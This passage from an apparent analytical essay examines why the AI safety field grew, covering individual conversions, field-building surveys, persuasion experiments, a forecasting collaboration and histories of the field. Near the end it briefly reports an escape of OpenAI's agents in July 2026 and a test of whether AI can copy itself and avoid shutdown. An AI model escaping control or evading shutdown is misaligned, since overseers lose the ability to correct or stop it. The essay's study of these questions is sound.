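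The reception of *Superintelligence* then made the biggest difference to Karnofsky. He had skimmed the book before publication and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, only more clearly. He expected AI researchers to ignore it or attack it. Instead it won praise from public figures, and Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, agreed that there was a problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and none of the researchers made his own argument about tools. A conference in early 2015 on the risks of AI confirmed his new view. By then he believed that the risk was real and that there was no established group of experts on it.

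The idea Karnofsky accepted in 2015 was nearly the same as the one he had resisted in 2007, but he had new evidence about who else found it reasonable. It would therefore be misleading to say simply that *Superintelligence* persuaded him. It is also unclear why experts and celebrities received the book better than MIRI's essays. One explanation, based on ideas, is that Bostrom was an Oxford philosopher and wrote more clearly. But the book also appeared two years after neural networks began to succeed, when AI was already in the news.

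Karnofsky names progress in AI as a separate, less important reason. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, were attracting excitement. They made him think that a system that acts might be easier to build than one that only advises, and that people might not be able to see how such systems worked. He had disagreed with Tallinn on almost exactly these points in 2011. His earlier emails make this part of his story more credible, because they show that he held the assumptions that the new methods called into question.

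*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) lists results that had impressed researchers. The best system's error rate in a well-known image-recognition contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained person's 5.1%. On a standard test of speech recognition, errors fell from about 24% in 2011 to about 8% in 2015. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five. But that match was in March 2016, a year after Karnofsky had accepted that the risk was real, so it can't have convinced him.

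During 2015, Karnofsky changed his mind about when to expect "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. By May 2016 he put the probability at 10% or more within 20 years. He wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that if he had thought the chance negligible, AI would still have been one of the foundation's causes, but he would not have given it such high priority. Donors seldom say so plainly what they would have done otherwise. On his account, ideas and the reactions of experts were enough to make AI one of the causes, and his view of how fast AI was advancing raised its priority.

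The results reached Karnofsky through people he already knew. He gave little weight to surveys and trend lines, and relied more on long discussions with Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three young researchers whom he called "close friends" and had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. One of his housemates, Nick Beckstead, had worked at Bostrom's institute. When the foundation made its grant to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then researchers at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister. Karnofsky had written in 2016 that his changing social circle was a minor factor, and had listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations. His friends could explain AI research to him far better than a newspaper could, but they came from the community that had been making the argument since 2007,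 so he heard what effective altruists thought of the results along with what the results meant.

### Belief before money

Both donors had formed their view before they gave, so their own spending did not produce their concern. Tallinn had read Yudkowsky for most of a year before he first donated. Karnofsky had spent years advising against donations to the Singularity Institute. The foundation first supported the field in 2015, when it helped to fund a set of research grants from the Future of Life Institute. It made AI a priority in 2016, when Karnofsky still saw few good grants ready to make and expected to invest mainly staff time. The grant to OpenAI followed in 2017.

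Other donors' money might have helped change Karnofsky's mind. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2015 conference that Karnofsky calls a major influence. The Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked while writing *Superintelligence*, also depended on funders. One donor's money can therefore be part of the reason for another donor's belief. It could also discourage another donor from giving. After Musk's $10 million gift, Karnofsky feared that the events that had convinced him had also convinced other donors, and that AI safety might no longer be neglected. He looked more closely and concluded that it still was. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at only about $1 million a year each.

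Karnofsky's belief came before his funding, but that order also doesn't show what caused the belief or its timing. Capability progress could have been a confounder. The success of neural networks after 2012 may have undermined his own assumptions, made experts readier to praise Bostrom's book, and moved Musk to give. In that case, Karnofsky's account of the order would be correct, but AI progress would still explain when the money arrived.

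This explanation can't cover every donor, because the writings alone convinced Tallinn. He started with $5,000, while the man who waited until 2015 soon had tens of millions of dollars to direct, most of it from Dustin Moskovitz. The difference in scale may reflect access to a fortune more than the power of arguments, but two donors are too few to tell.

### Two scientists and the systems they made possible

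Hinton and Bengio also knew of the concern for years before it troubled them much. In 2015 *The New Yorker* reported a conversation in which Hinton told Bostrom that he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070. Bengio signed an open letter that followed the early 2015 conference, but so did many people who weren't very afraid of AI. Karnofsky thought the letter was too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom's argument.

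In May 2023, as he left Google, Hinton told *The New York Times* that he no longer believed machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or even further. The systems themselves had changed his mind. GPT-4 has far fewer connections than a human brain but contains much more knowledge than any one person, which suggested to him that its way of learning might be better than the brain's. He also said that many copies of a program can share whatever one of them learns, which people cannot do. Bengio signed the letter calling for a pause in March 2023, after trying ChatGPT. In July he told a United States Senate committee that he and other leading researchers had once expected human-level AI in decades or even centuries, and now thought it might take a few years or a couple of decades.

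The argument that very capable machines could be dangerous had been available to both scientists all along, and they changed their minds when such machines seemed close. Their shift resembles Karnofsky's 2015 change of mind about timing more than his change of mind about whether the risk was real. Hinton's 2015 remark shows that he had already discussed the question with the field's best-known author without changing his plans.

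Money seems to have played little role in changing Hinton's and Bengio's minds. Hinton worked for Google, which had no obvious reason to fund warnings about AI. Open Philanthropy gave Bengio's institute in Montreal about $2.4 million for safety research in 2017, but he did not become a prominent voice on the danger until 2023. The grant may have made him more receptive by putting students who cared about safety near him, but it did not have the quick effect that critics of the donors sometimes suggest.

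Capability progress was not enough on its own to change minds either. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio for the same line of work. He used the same kinds of system and heard the same arguments, but in 2023 he publicly dismissed the fear that AI would take over the world. His job at Meta, which was developing large language models, may not explain this, since Hinton had spent a decade at Google. Their disagreement seems to come from different views of what language models lack, and their skill in building such models did not settle it.

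### A sceptic eleven years later

Matthews, a journalist, had written for the *Washington Post* about people who took well-paid jobs so they could give to global health charities. He thought of effective altruism mostly as a movement for bed nets and better treatment of farm animals. In 2015 he attended one of its conferences and was surprised to find that most conversations were about AI. The main panel included Bostrom, Russell, Musk and Nate Soares of MIRI. Matthews wrote in Vox that a movement able to do great good for poor people and animals risked being distracted by a technology that did not exist.

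By 2026 he worked for Coefficient Giving, a foundation Karnofsky had once led, and he said publicly that he had been badly wrong. His old reasoning was close to Karnofsky's before 2013. He had assumed that if the danger were real, scientists would be issuing joint warnings and banks and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He now thinks such institutions are worse at predicting the future than he had supposed, or have little incentive to try. He also admits that he was biased against anything that sounded like futurism.

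Karnofsky gave up this reasoning after asking AI researchers what they thought and finding few worked-out objections. Matthews gave it up after watching AI improve far beyond what most computer scientists had expected. He also mentions people he met at the conference, including Olah, who helped create interpretability research and co-founded Anthropic, and Amanda Askell, then a philosophy student, who went on to shape the character of Anthropic's models. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, from the same community, made forecasts about AI in 2025 that he considers very accurate, except that they underestimated the companies' revenue.

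Matthews changed his mind about AI's importance and about whom to trust, and only indirectly about extinction. He says he was wrong to dismiss the possibility that AI would transform society, but he does not claim that the people he met in 2015 were right about every danger. Someone could accept all of this and still doubt, as some of his readers do, that the early safety community changed anything. His case is therefore weaker evidence that AI safety's central argument spread than it may first appear.

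| | Met the arguments | Took them seriously | AI progress cited | First notable action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | 2007 | By about 2009 | None at the time | Gave $5,000 in about 2009 |
| Karnofsky | 2007 | By early 2015 | Deep learning and reinforcement learning | Helped to fund research grants in 2015 |
| Hinton | By 2015 | 2023 | GPT-4 and similar systems | Left Google in 2023 |
| Bengio | By 2015 | 2023 | ChatGPT | Signed the pause letter in 2023 |
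| Matthews | By 2015 | By 2026 | AI's progress since 2015 | Retracted his criticism in 2026 |

Four of the five first heard the concern at least eight years before they acted on it or took it up publicly. The arguments changed little during those years, so they can't explain the timing on their own. But all four had already heard of the danger when AI improved, so their cases don't show how someone who had never heard the arguments would have reacted to ChatGPT.

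### How far to trust these accounts

It is easier to check what people say they used to believe than why they say they changed their minds. Karnofsky's memory of his early doubts matches what he wrote in 2010 and 2011. Hinton remembers expecting human-level AI to take 30 to 50 years or more, which roughly fits the date of 2070 he gave in 2015. Tallinn's story relies more on his own and Yudkowsky's recollections, since the profile appeared about a decade after the events. The interviewer in Effective Altruism Global's *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018* (2018) remembers hearing him speak at a Singularity Summit in about 2010, which gives some support for the story's dates.

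Documents can't confirm a person's reasons in the same way. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but they explained their choice by its quality and denied that position had mattered. A donor who says that a book's reception changed his mind may be right, or he may be giving the reason that seems most sensible to him when his friends or the general excitement about AI mattered more. Karnofsky, unusually, considers whether stubbornness or a wish to avoid association with low-status people had slowed him down. He says it doesn't feel that way, but that he knows of no good way to find out.

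Hindsight affects Matthews most, because he judged the community after one of its large predictions had come true. People whose odd predictions fail are rarely reassessed in this way. Matthews knows this, and mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of enthusiasts for future technology, as a case where similar speculation went badly wrong. Karnofsky published his explanation in 2016, long before ChatGPT, so he could not have fitted it to the events that now seem to prove him right. But he was explaining a large new commitment to the public, and a foundation has good reason to present such decisions as careful responses to evidence.

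People's employers and investments also give them reasons to tell their stories in a certain way. Matthews works for the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, which benefits when a former critic changes his mind. He may still be sincere, since people also take jobs with organisations they have come to agree with. Tallinn has invested in companies that gain when the public believes AI will be powerful, although he has called for a pause in their work. Hinton's resignation makes a financial motive unlikely, but his warning implies that his life's work succeeded beyond expectations, which most scientists would find at least partly welcome.

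A larger problem is that testimony tends to leave out people who weren't persuaded. People who read Yudkowsky in 2007 and shrugged have no reason to write about it, and magazines don't profile them. Karnofsky tried to correct for this in 2016 by seeking out AI researchers who might disagree with him. He asked for 35 conversations and had held 25 when he reported the results. He found only a couple of strong sceptics, fewer than he expected, but a few prominent researchers he suspected were highly sceptical declined to talk. If two of the 25 were strong sceptics, the share was 8%. If the ten missing researchers were all strong sceptics too, it was 34%. The true figure was probably between the two, since some of the ten may only have been busy.

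Some people who were not persuaded said so publicly. Karnofsky quotes Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, who compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ng knew the field at least as well as Karnofsky's advisers and had seen the same results. A collection of conversion stories leaves out people like him, which makes both the arguments and the technology look more persuasive than they were. Researchers can use surveys to ask the same questions of people who changed their minds and people who did not.

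## Surveys and persuasion experiments

In 2020 and 2023, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, surveyed people about what had led them into AI safety and related work, but it chose people who had already joined or seemed likely to. It ran the surveys partly to learn whether its own grants for recruitment and training had worked. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) reports the main results for 2023. Asya Bergal is on the team that makes those grants, and she wrote the article to persuade more people to take up field-building. The team gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

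### What people in the field say influenced them

The team received answers from 329 people in 2023, including employees of AI companies, staff of AI safety organisations and promising people early in their careers. The team was interested in global catastrophic risks generally, so some respondents may have worked on dangers other than AI, such as pandemics. It asked each respondent to name the four biggest influences on their career, without giving a list to choose from. Sixty percent named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. The table lists the main answers and two training programmes.

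| Influence | Respondents who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Writing by William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism | 17 | 5% |
| Lightcone, including LessWrong | 15 | 5% |
| Writing by the philosopher Peter Singer | 14 | 4% |
| Open Philanthropy itself | 14 | 4% |
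| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Writing by Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher of existential risk | 12 | 4% |
| MATS, a research fellowship | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course | 5 | 2% |

Bergal's full list contains 426 mentions. If everyone named four influences, there were 1,316 mentions in all, so about two-thirds were of things not on the list. Some people named their partner or their own curiosity.

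The answers do not clearly separate money from ideas. University groups, 80,000 Hours and the conferences received 186 mentions in total, and the writings of seven authors received 106. But donors pay for a student group's organisers and food, and its members read and argue about Bostrom. Someone who names the group may be thinking of the arguments they first heard there.

Capability progress hardly appears. No AI system is on the list, although OpenAI had released GPT-3, an impressive language model, in 2020. This is partly because the answers mostly describe influences from 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect. The wording of the question probably matters too. In the 2020 survey, which Bergal describes as similar, Open Philanthropy asked what had increased people's expected positive impact beyond the "default outcome" for others of similar ability and background. It told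 respondents to leave out things like going to university if most of their peers had gone too.

A respondent who followed that instruction would also leave out GPT-3, because their classmates could read about it just as easily. This is the same problem as Mackie's man with skin cancer and his equally exposed colleagues. Better AI could have been necessary for all 329 careers without appearing in anyone's top four. Even without that instruction, respondents would probably leave out AI progress, since people tend to explain their lives by what was particular to them. One researcher whose career Bergal summarises became more worried as language models improved, but when asked what had mattered most, he named his student group, a conversation and an internship.

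### Who answered and who asked

Bergal warns that the 2023 sample was ad hoc. Some respondents came through field-building organisations, which would raise the share who credited such organisations. Respondents also knew that a funder was running the survey and may have had its grantees in mind.

Answers to the 2020 survey varied with the form of the question. When people named their influences unprompted, Open Philanthropy came 13th or 15th, depending on the measure. When they rated a list of 34 organisations, writings and meeting places, it came first or second. Open Philanthropy's staff advised readers to mostly ignore the high ranking, because the survey was not anonymous to them and respondents may have credited the foundation with the influence of other groups it funded. The staff also examined 50 respondents closely and found that about a fifth contradicted themselves, naming one organisation,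 work or group among their most important influences but ranking a different one above it when they saw the list.

The 60% figure comes from the open question, so it is probably less inflated than it would have been if respondents had chosen from a list. Another organisation, Rethink Priorities, got similar results when its *EA Survey 2020* asked a much larger group of effective altruists what had most helped them to have a positive impact. The most common answers were personal contact with other effective altruists, 80,000 Hours, GiveWell and local groups. The funder's involvement therefore can't be the whole reason that such groups score well, although effective altruists are not the same population as AI safety workers.

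Selection bias is a more serious problem than politeness. For the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy asked advisers to recommend people whose careers looked especially valuable, and some of those advisers worked at organisations that respondents would later rate. It invited 242 people, offered each $200, and got 217 replies to a questionnaire that took about three hours. This high response rate does not make up for the people it never invited. Eli Rose, who ran the survey, says it is mainly data about success stories and captures little about people who started towards this work and turned away.

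An invented example shows why it matters how many people would join the field without a group. Suppose 1,000 interested students attend university groups and 100 of them join the field, while 90 of 1,000 similar students at universities without groups also join. More than half of these 190 people could sincerely name a group as an influence, but the groups added only 10 people, about 5% of the total. If only 10 of the students without groups had joined, the groups would have added 90. In both cases, a survey of people in the field would find that most named a group.

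One comparison in Rose's results comes closer to separating these effects. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40% to 55% of all the credit that respondents gave to groups of any kind, while groups at some other top-ranked universities, such as Princeton and MIT, received little. Students at every leading university could follow the same progress in AI, so the difference suggests that local organisers mattered. But Rose points out that some groups started later than others, and students who already cared about these questions may have been more likely to choose Oxford.

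### From the survey to the field's growth

80,000 Hours cites the 2023 survey to support its judgement that AI safety would have grown much less without field-building. It gives the figure as "over 60%", slightly higher than Bergal's. 80,000 Hours has a stake in this conclusion because it was the second most common answer in the survey and is one of the team's larger grantees.

If the survey represented the whole field, and everybody in the 60% would have stayed out without the programme they named, 440 of the 1,100 people McAleese counted in 2025 would remain. The field had a few dozen people in 2017, so it would still have grown about tenfold. That is "not nearly as much" growth, but most people would still call it rapid.

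The true loss would be smaller if many of the 60% would have found another way into the field. One of Bergal's colleagues says he probably would have reached AI governance work regardless, but that a grant and a fellowship got him there much faster. The loss would be larger if some of the 60% founded organisations that now employ people in the other 40%, because counting each respondent once misses the jobs that depend on a founder. The head of Apollo Research told Bergal that the organisation would not exist without MATS.

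The survey is also limited as evidence about growth, because much of the increase in staff and nearly all of the increase in papers came after the period most of its answers describe. Bergal thinks people now often encounter AI safety directly, whereas before 2023 many more arrived through effective altruism. The survey is therefore stronger evidence about the field of 2022, which was small and closely connected to its funders, than about the thousands of papers that followed.

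### How many careers BlueDot changed

80,000 Hours also estimates the effect of a single organisation, BlueDot Impact, which has taught more than 7,000 people since 2021. Nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time jobs in AI safety. 80,000 Hours says that even if the courses made each of those people only about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot would be responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers.

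The calculation multiplies 1,000 people by 10%, so the answer moves in step with a percentage that 80,000 Hours assumed and nobody has measured.

| Share of the 1,000 who would not have joined without the course | Careers added | Joining without the course (of 7,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 990 |
| 5% | 50 | 950 |
| 10% | 100 | 900 |
| 30% | 300 | 700 |
| 50% | 500 | 500 |

The last column shows what the assumption implies would have happened without the courses. At 10%, 900 of the 7,000 participants would have found jobs in AI safety anyway, and the courses raised the rate from about 12.9% to 14.3%. An experiment that turned away half of its applicants at random would need about 9,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting such a small difference, which is more than BlueDot has ever taught. If half of the 1,000 owed their careers to the course, about 300 people in each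 group would be enough. A trial of practical size could therefore detect a very large effect, but could not distinguish 80,000 Hours' estimate from no effect.

The estimate works better for career advice, which is what 80,000 Hours uses it for. BlueDot has seven staff. If its courses caused even 0.7% of the 1,000 careers, they added seven people to the field, which roughly offsets the seven staff who might have done research instead. Someone choosing a job can be quite uncertain about the percentage and still reach the same decision. Explaining what made AI safety grow requires a more precise percentage, because 10 careers would be a negligible part of the field and 500 would be a large one.

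The figure of nearly 1,000 alumni is also hard to reconcile with McAleese's total, because it would mean that about nine-tenths of the whole field had taken a BlueDot course. BlueDot probably counts more kinds of job as AI safety, or McAleese's total is too low, or both. Adding a qualified person also does not always add a job. 80,000 Hours says that some vacancies in the field attract hundreds of applicants but that few have the skills employers want. If two alumni apply for one grant-funded post, BlueDot has improved the choice of candidates without making the field larger.

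### What AI researchers know and think

Surveys of AI researchers avoid some of these problems because most respondents do not work on safety. Many had not encountered safety ideas even in 2022, eight years after Bostrom's book came out. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that Vael Gates interviewed nearly 100 researchers and found that only 39% had heard of AI alignment.

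*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics, and found that 67% knew at least a little about the alignment problem. That may reflect the publicity of 2023, but the two surveys differ too much in sample and question to show a trend. Familiarity was much lower for more specialised ideas, with only 37% knowing at least a little about instrumental convergence, the theory that advanced AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation.

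Respondents who knew AI safety concepts tended to be more worried. Of those who knew scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. If so, AI safety could still grow much more through the spread of its ideas, since most researchers don't yet know them well.

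The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. This is weak evidence that learning about the idea makes people more concerned. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, and most of them came from a safety fellowship in Cambridge. They know the vocabulary and have the worries that go with their job, so they could produce some of the correlation by themselves. Causation may also run the other way, because people who are worried about AI have a reason to read about it. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* has the same problem. It finds that respondents to AI Impacts' 2022 survey who had thought more about human-level AI were more concerned, but a survey taken at one time cannot show whether the thinking or the concern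 came first.

Field directly tested the effect of reading. Participants rated nine statements about AI, read a randomly assigned text, and rated the statements again. The texts were a piece by Stuart Russell, a warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic AI forecast *Situational Awareness*, and a *WIRED* article that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text. On a five-point scale, the average answers of two groups that size would have to differ by about 0.7 points to be statistically significant, which is a large effect to expect from a short reading. The result shows that a few pages did not transform experts' views, but it does not show that arguments fail to persuade them.

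AI Impacts' own surveys cover many more researchers and repeat the same questions. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The year by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. But the median probability that AI would cause human extinction, or some similarly permanent loss of power, was 5% in both rounds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for the same question in 2023, from 1,321 answers. The share of researchers who wanted society to give safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022, but only to 70% in 2023.

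These surveys suggest that the dramatic progress of that year made the typical researcher expect powerful AI sooner but not think it more dangerous. Karnofsky, Hinton and Bengio also came to expect it sooner, and for people who already gave the danger some weight, a closer date may have been reason enough to act. A steady median can hide changes in opinion, because many people answer with round numbers and each survey had different respondents. Still, the results count against the idea that ChatGPT persuaded AI researchers of the danger. They also suggest that something before ChatGPT had made safety research more respectable. Early language models, writings on AI safety and the field's first conferences are all possible causes.

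### Headlines and public talks

An experiment can isolate the effect of an argument by showing it to some people and not others. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich, ran the largest such experiment on stories about AI's dangers, to test critics' claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, recruited 10,800 people online for three experiments between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five news headlines with short opening texts about catastrophic risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York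 Times* so that the headlines would differ in content but not tone.

The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the last, or about 7% of the scale's range. The effect on a ten-point scale in the last experiment was 0.31 points, and it was no longer significant after correction for the many hypotheses tested.

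Reading about catastrophe did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, participants who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. In the third, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. In every group, people thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

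This weakens the idea that safety grew by drawing the public's concern away from ethics, but not the idea that it grew by drawing funders and institutions away. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the experiments leave open whether existential-risk stories affect funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. A foundation has a fixed budget, so a grant to one field can leave less money for another even if the trustees worry about both.

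The headlines did not isolate the effect of ideas either, because they also changed what people thought AI could do, as capability progress does. A headline saying that experts fear a loss of control gives readers both an argument and news about AI.

Other tests suggest that harms closer to home alarm the public more than extinction does. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, reports that concern rises when the subject is something like lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. If public concern made research fields grow, AI ethics, which studies many of these harms, should have outgrown AI safety, but it grew far more slowly at the conferences that Silva and Oduro examined. The arguments for AI safety probably had their effect by persuading a small number of people with unusual interests, not the wider public.

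Kestin and Soares come closer to measuring that kind of persuasion. In March 2026 Nate Soares, MIRI's president, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. He gave a 13-minute talk, spoke for about 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections, and took questions. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same anonymous questions before and afterwards.

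| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |
| All who answered both times | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 points |

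The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Newcomers changed their estimates more, which fits the idea that arguments matter most to people who haven't heard them. The fall among experts came from two people out of ten and could easily be chance. There was no control group, so some of the rise could reflect the mood in the room or a wish to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the researchers. The audience was also unusual because its average estimate before Soares spoke was already three times the average among AI researchers in 2023.

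The larger problem with both experiments is that they measure belief in a danger, which is very different from working on it. In a 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 77% of Field's experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Hardly any of these people work in AI safety. A change of 0.28 points on a questionnaire, or of 12 points after a talk, does not show how many people later applied for a job in the field. Bergal speculates that courses and events help people take that step, especially when they attend in person with others at a similar career stage, because those who had followed the subject only in a detached way, perhaps online, start to consider a career change more seriously. If that is right, the 2023 survey and the persuasion experiments are about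 successive steps, and effects on belief can be large while recruitment stays small for lack of groups, mentors and salaries.

### Forecasters who argued for months

Hours of careful argument might change minds where headlines don't. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make better predictions, tried this in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), about half of the 170 participants were experts on particular risks and half "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting near-term events. They debated 59 questions, typically for dozens of hours. Participants could read one another's reasons and change their forecasts, and the organisers offered incentives for doing this well. At the end, the median AI expert put the probability of AI causing human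 extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

The institute then brought together 22 people for a more intensive attempt in April and May 2023, which Open Philanthropy funded. Half were "concerned", all experts suggested by Open Philanthropy's staff and the wider effective altruist community. The other half were "sceptics", nine superforecasters and two experts. For eight weeks they read, wrote, held video calls and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant 31.

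*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. The sceptics' median barely moved even though they had spent more time reading and discussing the arguments than most people ever will, and could summarise them well. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave a reason unrelated to the debate, that policymakers and the public had started to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

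Such stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of researchers who had taken part in similar collaborations. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said that it was complicated. The AI sceptics and the concerned participants gave closer answers when asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including a collapse in human well-being. The median sceptic put the probability at 30% and the median concerned participant at 40%. The sceptics expected such changes to come slowly. When asked by what year AI would have displaced people as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

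The sceptics typically did not find theoretical arguments persuasive, but said they would change their estimates if real systems showed the dangerous abilities that the theories predicted. One of the best questions the groups found for narrowing their disagreement was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would discover by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups' estimates, roughly 1.2 points out of 22.7. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 looks like the sort of evidence the sceptics had in mind, and asking the same 22 people for new estimates would be a fair test of whether it changes the sceptics' views as they predicted.

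### Capability held constant

In all of these experiments, the researchers varied the arguments people heard while AI itself stayed the same. Random assignment to a headline is a strong design because both groups are exposed to the same outside events in the same week. But ChatGPT had already been released, so the experiments measure what an argument adds when capable AI is present, which may be very different from what it would have added in 2012.

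In the invented field from the earlier tables, introducing the ideas brings in 300 people when there is money but no capability progress, and 900 when there are both. An experiment in 2024 could at best have found the 900. A researcher who attributed all 900 to ideas and only the remaining 200 to capability progress would be crediting ideas with 600 people who would not have joined without better AI. An experiment could also understate the effect of ideas. Arguments had a tiny effect on the 11 sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, but that may hold only until the demonstrations they are waiting for arrive.

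A better experiment would vary both causes. Researchers could show some participants what a 2019 AI system could do and others what a current one can do, then give half of each group the argument for extinction risk. If the argument moved people much further after the modern demonstration, the causes interact. The design is expensive because detecting an interaction takes about four times as many participants as detecting a single effect of the same size. It would also vary only people's awareness of AI, not AI itself, and most participants would already have used a chatbot. Repeating Hoes and Gilardi's headlines word for word on new participants every year would avoid the need for a demonstration. A growing effect would suggest that better AI was making the same argument more persuasive, although the effect could also shrink because more people had already heard the argument.

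## Histories that combine the three causes

Outside such experiments, ideas, money and capability progress all changed at once. Scholarly histories of AI safety mostly describe how the three affected one another and do not name a main cause. Their accounts are more realistic than single-cause explanations but harder to test, because an account that includes every cause may seem to fit any evidence.

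### What the histories cover

Campos and Schiff (2024) studied the philanthropic side of the field through books, articles and news reports. They describe a culture that grew out of rationalism, effective altruism and transhumanism, the belief that technology can take people beyond their current limits. In their account, this culture and its closeness to major donors help explain how the community gained influence in AI companies during the boom of the 2010s. Its members were already in place when ChatGPT brought AI to wide public attention.

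Campos and Schiff also describe how donors and industry changed the field's ideas. From 2015, influence moved from MIRI to newcomers, most prominently Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky. The newcomers expected AI to improve gradually and thought engineers could probably make it safe, so they favoured experiments on real systems. Campos and Schiff credit such work at OpenAI, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), with helping to bring the subject into mainstream academia.

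Their evidence is stronger on who knew whom than on what the connections achieved. They don't estimate how the field would have grown with fewer donors, and they call for interviews and historical research. They focus on philanthropy, so they mostly leave out company spending on safety staff.

Burden et al. divide their history of the arguments into an era of speculation before 2000, an era in which Yudkowsky and Bostrom reasoned formally about machines that pursue a goal, and a modern era in which deep learning gave researchers real systems to study. They show that the arguments changed. Christiano, for example, questioned the early assumption that AI would improve in a sudden leap, because a new technology usually follows slightly worse versions of itself. Ben Garfinkel questioned the step from "most possible designs are dangerous" to "engineers will build a dangerous one". Most combinations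 of open and closed windows leave an aeroplane with at least one window open, for instance, but engineers don't build aeroplanes that way. The ideas that a newcomer met in 2022 were therefore partly a product of AI progress and of the researchers whom earlier ideas had drawn into the field.

Burden et al. first write that the publicity for *Superintelligence* "may have contributed" to the increase in research and funding, but in their conclusion they write more confidently that recent progress is due "in no small part" to the book and deep learning. They offer no counts or comparisons to justify the firmer wording, and they say little about who paid for the research. They wrote when language models were, in their words, "generally not that useful" for practical tasks, so their history stops before most of the growth in papers.

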